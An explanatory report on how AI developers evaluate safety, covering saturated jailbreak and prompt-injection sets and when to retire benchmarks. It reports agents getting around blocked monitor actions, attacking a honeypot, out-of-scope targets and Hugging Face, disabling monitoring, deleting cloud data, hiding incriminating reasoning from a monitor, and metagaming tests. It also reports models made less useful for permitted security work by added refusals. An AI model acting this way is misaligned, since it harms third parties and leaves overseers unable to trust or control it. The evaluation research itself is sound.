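Two models that differ by less than a point on single attempts differ by more than 50 points at 100 attempts. Allowing repeated attempts makes differences between models measurable again on a saturated test, and it matches the threat better because a real attacker can keep trying.

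Allowing many attempts also magnifies grader errors. If the grader wrongly marks one safe answer in 1,000 as unsafe, even a model that never gives unsafe help will score only about 90% at 100 attempts. OpenAI acknowledges that both the model and the grader have to be robust at high attempt counts, expects results to vary more there, and described its July results as directional rather than definitive.

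For Astra, OpenAI tried to separate general resistance from resistance to familiar attackers. It generated half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak sets with an attacker whose output it had not used in training, and the attackers in the multi-turn test also differed from those in training. Astra improved on its predecessors in both tests. The fixed sets are less informative about how much it improved, because their prompts came from models instructed to jailbreak earlier GPT models. OpenAI writes that it expects lower scores for GPT-5.5 and Sol for that reason.

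The tests could still show a decline two months later. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra in early tests, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). The company adjusted the point at which the models refuse high-risk requests, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, considers the problem partly mitigated. However, a model that refuses more will resist more attacks whether or not it has become better at recognising them. Infobae also reports that OpenAI had tightened its default cybersecurity restrictions and found the new models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work.

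### Estimating failures in ordinary use

All these tests use cases chosen for their difficulty, so none of them measures how often a model fails in normal use. OpenAI estimates that rate with deployment simulation. It takes past ChatGPT conversations, removes the assistant's last reply, has the new model write a replacement, and uses an automatic labeller to look for disallowed content. Using conversations with GPT-5.5, OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies by GPT-5.6 Sol would violate its harassment policy.

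To check the method, the company simulated GPT-5.5 on its own past traffic and compared the result with the rates it had observed. The median error was a factor of 1.2, which would put the harassment rate between about 7 and 10 per 100,000. Errors were larger for rare categories, and this check can't capture changes in what people ask between the simulation and the release.

At a rate of 8.6 violations per 100,000 replies, an evaluator needs about 35,000 replies for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. OpenAI found two statistically significant changes from GPT-5.5 to Sol: disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07%, and disallowed mental-health answers fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. Detecting a rise like the one in sexual content with 80% power takes roughly 185,000 replies per model at OpenAI's significance threshold of 0.1. OpenAI also did not correct for testing several categories,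 so one of the two changes could easily be a false alarm. Adversarial subsets are attractive because a few hundred items can contain more failures than 100,000 ordinary conversations.

Results from difficult test sets can differ from results with real users. In August 2026 the updated Sol did significantly worse than GPT-5.5 Instant in simulated conversations about self-harm, which OpenAI had built around cases its models handled badly. When OpenAI tested the model online with real users, it saw no increase in undesirable responses. The difficult set may have made a small problem look larger, or the problem may have been too rare to appear in the online test. OpenAI planned to investigate.

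For Astra, OpenAI applied the method to 54,218 programming tasks that its own employees had given to earlier models. A monitoring model flagged serious misbehaviour, such as disabling monitoring systems or deleting cloud data without asking, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. Even if no task produced a flag for both models, the paired test gives a p-value below 0.001, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The monitor is a more plausible explanation, because it judged misbehaviour from the models' written reasoning, and the same card reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. Some of the drop in flags could therefore reflect misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

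### Alignment tests built after training

OpenAI also tests alignment, here meaning whether a model respects limits set by its users or environment. These scores improved so much with Astra that readers needed to know whether the model had trained on similar material. On 9 September 2026, six days after publication, OpenAI amended the card to explain which tests it had built after training. The table shows how often each model failed at maximum reasoning effort.

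| Test | Relation to Astra's training | Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrying or getting around an action that a safety monitor has blocked | Built after training ended | 5% | 0% |
| Looking for a way around a warning or an access restriction | Built after training ended | 64% | 19% |
| Attacking a planted target during a very hard security task | No training environments made to imitate it | 55.4% | 0% |

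The planted target is known as a honeypot. OpenAI developed the test after an incident in July 2026, when its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face while working on difficult security problems. For the test, OpenAI took some of the hardest problems in ExploitGym, a security benchmark, and hid a second copy of the answer in a nearby system that the model had no permission to attack. OpenAI writes that it did not build honeypot training environments to target this test or reproduce the incident. But Astra's training penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks, and the test is meant to show whether that training carries over.

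The test was built after training, so the model can't have memorised its items, and the result is stronger evidence than a high score on an old set. Selection still affects the result, because OpenAI designed the honeypot around something its earlier agents had done. An older model was therefore likely to do badly on it, and the drop from 55.4% to zero probably overstates the general improvement in behaviour. OpenAI cautions that a rate of zero on two planted systems doesn't show that Astra would respect every boundary.

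A weakness that had vanished on the developer's test of Astra was still present on a related test by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute simulated hard security tasks with internet access apparently left on by accident, and Astra attacked out-of-scope targets, for example by offering malicious code to an open-source project. This happened in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in two of 500 when they explicitly ruled it out.

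The institute also observed that Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for a model's reasoning about how others will grade or monitor it, and recommends treating affected tests much like contaminated ones. In tests by Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models, Astra mentioned being under evaluation in 41.1% of samples, against 27.7% for GPT-5.5. Fresh variants don't protect against this kind of contamination, because a model can recognise that an item is a test without having seen it before. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of metagaming than GPT-6 Astra.

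### Other developers and outside checks

Anthropic's recent results show a similar difference between simple and longer tests. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model's performance on standard safety, wellbeing and bias tests as broadly comparable to that of Claude Opus 5. Harmless answers to single requests were slightly less common, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. Results changed more clearly in multi-turn conversations, improving on biological weapons and declining on surveillance and influence operations. Opus 5.5 matched or outperformed its predecessor on every prompt-injection test in the card, but it refused malicious requests in agent settings less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated.

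On 13 November 2026, Anthropic published a paper arguing that a model's refusal rate on isolated requests can be a poor guide to how it behaves in practice, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Google DeepMind uses both automated safety tests and specialists who try to break its Gemini models, and it reports content safety separately from advanced capabilities.

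Outsiders can seldom check these figures, because the developers keep most items private and publish totals instead of item-by-item results. Secrecy keeps a test off the web, but the developer still holds both the test and the training data. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that it and Anthropic had tried a partial remedy that summer. Each company ran its internal safety tests on the other's public models, which it had not trained.

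Gray Swan's public tracker allows a wider comparison because it runs the same tests on models from many developers. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which relays TechCrunch's reporting, puts the chance that at least one of 15 hidden-instruction attacks succeeds at 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, 2.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon, with Anthropic's Claude models close behind. The test still separates models across the market, but it has little room left to rank the leaders.

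## Written rules for keeping, replacing, archiving or retiring a subset

OpenAI gave reasons when it dropped its saturated safety sets, but didn't specify a score or number of failures at which a set must be dropped. Several researchers and developers have written more general rules. They agree that a saturated test can't show improvement, but disagree about what to do with it.

### Seven reasons to retire a benchmark

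*Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) proposes seven reasons to deprecate a benchmark, that is, to stop using it to evaluate current and future models. Full deprecation is the same as retirement in this reference. Partial deprecation means updating the benchmark so that its sound parts stay in use.

| Reason | Problem | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Scores are at or near the ceiling | None specified |
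| Contamination | Models have memorised items | Update, for example by removing leaked items |
| Statistical bias | One answer is so common that always giving it scores well | Update by rebalancing the items |
| Annotation errors | Many answer keys are wrong | Update if the errors are few, otherwise retire the affected part or the whole |
| Task obsolescence | The task no longer matters, or models have solved it | Retire |
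| Invalidated assumptions | The test relies on a simplification that no longer holds | Retire |
| Semantic drift | The meaning of the task or its labels has changed | None specified |

The shop's 200 return questions meet three of these criteria. Version 4 has saturated them, the customer is too late to make a return in 180 of them, and two have wrong answer keys. Annotation errors can also justify retiring one part of a benchmark and keeping the rest. San Joaquin and colleagues cite a review of MMLU that found errors in 57% of the virology questions it analysed, but only 6.49% of questions overall.

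Oddly, the list has no suggested response to saturation, the usual reason for retiring an adversarial subset. It also has no thresholds. San Joaquin and colleagues say that setting them was beyond the scope of their paper, and they compare the criteria to case law, in which precedents gradually show what the rules require. This approach is sensible for benchmarks that range from 50 to 50,000 items, but it leaves the decision to people with an interest in the outcome, as the researchers describe. Companies have little reason to retire a test on which their models look best, and benchmark makers want to protect their earlier work.

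Akhtar and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers write the procedure for revising, expanding or retiring a test while they design the test, and apply that procedure once the best models' scores are statistically indistinguishable. A rule written before anyone has seen scores is harder to adjust to get a convenient result.

The process that San Joaquin and colleagues propose has three phases:

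- **Assessment.** Evaluators regularly review score trends, published criticism and feedback from users, and decide which parts of the benchmark are still valid.
- **Reporting.** They publish the reason with its evidence, a timetable, a replacement if one exists, and advice on how to read past results.
- **Notification.** They post a notice where the benchmark first appeared, mark it in catalogues much as journals mark retracted papers, and contact users whose evaluations depend on it.

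Much of this guidance comes from *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (2021), in which Luccioni and colleagues studied datasets that stayed in circulation after their owners had withdrawn them. They propose a central archive and a report covering the reasons for withdrawal, a plan for carrying it out and limiting harm, a way to appeal, a timeline, rules for later access, and checks by publishers. San Joaquin and colleagues argue that benchmarks are easier to retire than training data, because nobody has to retrain a model and researchers can immediately run a replacement on the same models.

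They would also let outsiders retire a benchmark, for example if its makers have run out of money. In one of their invented scenarios, a government safety institute asks a university group to retire a test of chemical knowledge, waits for a set period without an answer, and then publishes the report itself. This would be hard to do for a company's private adversarial subset, because outsiders can't see the items.

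Their sample reports describe real flaws in SWE-bench, the larger set from which OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified, but use fictional timetables. One sets November 2025 as the deadline for switching to SWE-bench Verified. Three months after that date, OpenAI published its audit of SWE-bench Verified and stopped reporting scores on it. A report that names a successor therefore needs someone responsible for updating it.

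### Ending a test's use or changing its purpose

Under Anthropic's January 2026 guide, a capability test (one that measures what an agent can do) "graduates" into a regression suite when its pass rate becomes high. The team runs that suite continuously instead of retiring the test.

San Joaquin and colleagues would stop running a retired test on new models, except for authorised uses such as research, while Anthropic would keep running a graduated test on every version. They differ largely because they address different audiences. San Joaquin and colleagues worry that published scores will mislead buyers and regulators, whereas Anthropic advises teams that need to know whether a recent change broke something. A developer can follow both by running the test internally and leaving its score out of public comparisons.

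They conflict more directly over enforcement. San Joaquin and colleagues suggest discouraging the use of retired benchmarks through compliance rules, and even blocking access to models because their developers tested them on such benchmarks. If these measures covered internal tests, they would punish developers for using a retired benchmark to check that nothing had broken.

If a model has memorised a test's answers, its high pass rate qualifies the test to graduate under Anthropic's approach, whereas San Joaquin and colleagues treat the contamination as a reason to change the test. As a safeguard, Anthropic says nobody should take a score at face value until someone has examined the test and read some transcripts. Reading transcripts can reveal a lenient grader, but a memorised answer may look just like one the model worked out.

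### What each option costs

Keeping the subset as a regression suite takes little new work, since the items and grader already exist. But the subset alone will usually miss small regressions. Suppose a version reliably passes every question and a change breaks 1% of them. With the 200 adversarial questions, the paired test would detect this about 2% of the time. Adding the 800 questions that version 1 answered correctly would raise the chance to 93%, at five times the running cost. Regression tests also need an owner. Anthropic got the best results when a dedicated team owned the shared infrastructure and product teams and subject experts wrote most of the tasks.

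More seriously, a team that sees 200 passes before every release may be falsely reassured and stop looking for the weakness, even if the assistant passes only because it has memorized the answers.

Repairing faulty items can greatly change a score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research results. It scored 95% after researchers fixed grading errors and unclear tasks and ran it in less restrictive software. Scores from before and after such a repair are not comparable. If only the answer key or grader changed, the developer can regrade saved answers, but if the question changed, the developer has to rerun older models on it. Repair also doesn't make the subset harder. With both keys corrected, the shop's version 4 would pass all 200 questions.

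Refreshing the subset with items that the current model fails makes it harder, but takes more drafts as models improve. The shop needed 1,000 drafts to get 200 failures from version 1, but would need about 10,000 with a version that fails 2% of them. If two in every 1,000 drafts still have wrong answer keys, the filter would keep about 20 faulty questions alongside the 200 real failures. Faulty items would then make up 9% of the new subset, compared with 1% of the old one.

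Refreshing the subset also renews its bias against the reference model, which would now be version 4. The new subset no longer covers weaknesses that only earlier versions had.

An easier way to get new items is to hold some back from the start. *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024) recommends keeping part of the collected data as a backup, to replace items that curators later have to remove. The shop could write 2,000 questions, use half of the resulting failures and keep the rest private. The backup would match the original in difficulty and reference model, so it could replace leaked items. It would not help if the assistant had learned the skill being tested, because the backup would be just as easy.

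Retiring the subset ends misleading comparisons and saves money, but it also ends the trend line. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, notes that each replacement takes new work, because someone has to assemble the test, persuade others to adopt it and standardise its use. The survey doesn't estimate how long benchmarks usually stay useful, and it leaves open whether that period is getting shorter. There is therefore little basis for retiring a subset at a fixed age.

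Organisations that combine many benchmarks into one score can lower a saturated benchmark's weight instead of retiring it. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) sets each benchmark's weight by multiplying three measures: how well it separates models, how many models have been tested on it, and how recent those models are. The weights are recalculated for each period, so a saturated benchmark gradually loses weight without a formal decision, and its past results remain. It could regain weight if models began to differ again. The drawback is that a stagnant benchmark also loses weight, even though the weakness it tests persists.

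Archiving costs the least, since it mainly requires storage and someone to answer requests. It accompanies retirement because it preserves the material that later checks need. For example, the replay study of saturated benchmarks was possible only because the researchers had transcripts of older models' answers.

### A procedure for deciding

The following five steps combine the rules above with the checks from earlier sections. No published source sets them out as one procedure, and nobody has tested them together.

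1. **Count the remaining failures.** Run the current version on the subset again, with the settings that later versions will use. If it fails fewer than six items, no successor can show a significant improvement in one run.
2. **Audit them.** Read every failure and a random sample of passes. Correct or remove faulty items and count again.
3. **Run fresh variants.** Write new items, filter them with the original reference model, and compare the current version's scores on the old and new items.
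4. **Check for contamination.** Search the training data and the model's standing instructions for the old items or close copies.
5. **Choose.** Use the number of sound failures and the size of the gap.

The quickest steps come first, since counting takes a single run and writing good variants can take weeks. The audit comes before the variants so that a faulty grader doesn't affect both sets. The contamination check comes after the variants because it helps explain a gap but doesn't determine what to do with the subset.

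| Sound failures left | Gap on fresh variants | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Six or more | Small | Keep the subset for comparisons and repair it |
| Six or more | Large | Compare versions on the fresh variants instead |
| Fewer than six | Small | Retire it from comparisons, archive it and add it to the regression suite |
| Fewer than six | Large | Retire and archive it, replace it with the fresh variants and treat the weakness as unsolved |

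The table does not cover every case. If the shop abolishes all its exceptions, the task is obsolete and the subset can be retired regardless of scores. A stagnant subset is worth keeping if many genuine failures remain.

Waiting until fewer than six failures remain is also too late to start work on a successor. Suppose the next version has a 50% chance of fixing each remaining failure and breaks nothing. The developer then needs 15 failures for an 80% chance of a significant result, so it is reasonable to begin writing the replacement when 15 sound failures remain. A single release can take the count from well above 15 to well below it, as version 3 did when the shop's failures fell from 60 to eight.

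### The shop's subset with a small gap and a large one

Version 4 fails two of the 200 questions, which is already below six. The audit shows that both questions have wrong answer keys. With the keys corrected, version 4 passes all 200, and regrading version 3's saved answers raises its score from 96% to 97%. The developers also read 50 randomly chosen passing answers and agree with the grader on all of them. By the rule of three, fewer than about 6% of passing answers should have failed.

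The shop then writes 1,000 new questions about exceptions at other shops and libraries and keeps the 200 that version 1 fails. On a second run, version 1 passes 20% of these. The filter has again kept mostly questions about customers who are too late for a refund, so the shop adds 100 unfiltered questions where the right answer is a refund. Version 4 grants 99 of those refunds, so it isn't refusing everyone.

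Suppose version 4 passes 197 of the 200 filtered variants, 1.5 points below its score on the old questions. An exact test for two separate sets of items gives a p-value of 0.25, so chance could easily explain the gap. The contamination check shows that the developers had trained version 4 on the old questions, which makes the old score worthless as evidence. The new score still counts because the shop wrote the variants after training ended. The 95% interval for version 4's failure rate on such questions runs from 0.5% to 4.3%.

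The shop can retire the 200 old questions from comparisons and run them as regression tests with the 800 that version 1 passed. It should add the fresh variants too, since version 4 never trained on them and can't be reciting their answers. The variants have only three failures left, so they can't serve as the next adversarial subset, and the shop has to look for a different weakness, perhaps by reading customers' complaints.

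**A large gap.** Suppose instead that version 4 passes only 120 of the 200 variants. The gap is 40 points, with a 95% interval of about 33 to 47. Version 1 passed 20% of the variants, so the fix helped with new questions, but far less than the old score implied. The contamination check again finds the old questions in the training data. Most of the 80 failures involve exceptions the old set hardly covered, such as opened packages.

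The weakness is still there. The shop should replace the old subset with the variants, which still produce plenty of failures, and keep the variants out of training. Because version 1 was again the reference model, the new set is not biased against version 4 in particular. The old questions could stay in the regression suite as a quick check, but they shouldn't count as evidence that the assistant understands exceptions.

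In both cases version 4 scores 100% on the corrected old subset. A rule based only on that pass rate would move the subset into the regression suite both times and miss the 80 failures in the second case.

### What to put in the archive

An archive record should let someone who was not involved understand what the old scores meant. The table shows one for the large-gap case.

| Field | The shop's entry |
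|---|---|
| Version | 1.1, which corrects two wrong answer keys in 1.0 |
| Items and access terms | 200 questions with keys, grader and test code, available to researchers on request |
| Reference model | Version 1 of the assistant, which failed every item in the run that selected them |
| Dates | Written in March, corrected and retired in November |
| Last scores | Version 1: 21%; version 2: 71%; version 3: 97%; version 4: 100%; answers to each question attached |
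| Reason | Saturated, 40-point gap on fresh variants, items found in version 4's training data |
| Successor | Version 2.0, with 200 new questions filtered by version 1 of the assistant |

The sample reports by San Joaquin and colleagues have fields for the version, reason, timetable and alternatives, and for a contact address, which the shop would benefit from adding. They have no fields for a reference model or last scores. An adversarial subset needs both, because a reader who doesn't know that the items were selected using version 1 will take its 21% score as a measure of ordinary performance.

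The version field matters whenever someone changes an item. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) proposes assigning a new version number each time a data file changes, and keeping the retirement report with the dataset's original description on a permanent page. It notes that researchers often go on using withdrawn datasets, even in peer-reviewed papers. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, similarly keeps leaderboard scores permanently and unchanged under the version in effect at the time, and treats them as comparable only within a version.

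Giving a precise reason is more useful than calling a test "outdated". *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) gives benchmarks separate scores for how well they distinguish models, how far they are from saturation, and how much influence they have. GSM8K and MMLU were still influential but scored low overall, mainly because they were saturated. C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark, had declined on all three measures. A saturated test may still suit weaker models if it is otherwise sound, but probably won't if it also does poorly on the other two measures.

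The record should include working code as well as questions. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy et al., 2024) advises makers to archive the data, code and documentation and to mark the benchmark clearly as "retired". The paper checked 24 benchmarks against 46 good practices and found that 17 had no easy-to-run script for reproducing the original results, while four had a script for only some of the results. It did not score retirement, because this could not be assessed in benchmarks that were still active.

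Publishing retired items lets anyone check the old scores, but the items may then enter training data, which would make them less useful as regression tests. Publishing a safety subset could also give attackers a list of prompts that once worked. Releasing items to researchers on request avoids most of these problems, if someone answers the requests.

### Running the same models on both sets

If the shop simply switched sets, its published score would drop from 100% to 60%, and readers might think the assistant had got worse. To prevent this misreading, the evaluator does a bridging run, which tests the same models on the old and new sets with the same settings, and publishes both scores for each model. These are possible results for the large-gap case.

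| Assistant | Old subset, corrected keys | New subset |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 21% | 20% |
| Version 2 | 71% | 45% |
| Version 3 | 97% | 58% |
| Version 4 | 100% | 60% |

The table connects the two trend lines and changes how the old one should be interpreted. Version 4's gain over version 3 is just significant on the old subset. On the new subset, version 4 passes only four more questions, which can't be significant under the paired test even if it failed no question that version 3 passed. The improvement may therefore be limited to the old questions.

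A bridging run works best while versions still get different scores on the old subset. Once several models score 100% on it, they can still score very differently on the new one. Four versions are also too few to fit a reliable conversion formula. Recht and colleagues could fit one for CIFAR-10 because they tested many models on both sets.

Older models must still be available, so developers should save their own old versions and test outside models before their providers withdraw them. M-GATE keeps the scores of models that are no longer accessible, but nobody can run those models on a new test.

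### When a developer stops reporting a score

A score that disappears from a developer's reports is weak evidence of saturation. Besides cost and strategy, Agarwal and Jain list these reasons a result may be missing: the developer may not have run the test, may have run it without publishing the result, or may have considered it irrelevant to the model. Outsiders usually can't tell which reason applies. The stronger prompt-injection set OpenAI used still separated two of its models in July 2026, two months before the company dropped it as saturated.

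If companies keep tests that flatter their models, as the incentives San Joaquin and colleagues describe suggest, they also have a reason to drop tests that don't. *Benchmark Health Index* reports that benchmarks known to be saturated appear less often in recent reports on leading models. This is consistent with developers abandoning saturated tests, but it can't show why a particular score is missing.

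Bridging data from other developers help only partly. Agarwal and Jain's survey reports that Sarvam-105B scored 90.6% on MMLU but gives no leading model's score for comparison. On MMLU-Pro, the harder successor, Sarvam-105B scored 81.7% and Claude Opus 5 scored 91.6%. The ten-point gap shows that MMLU-Pro can separate these two models, but we don't know whether MMLU still can because Claude Opus 5's score on it is missing.
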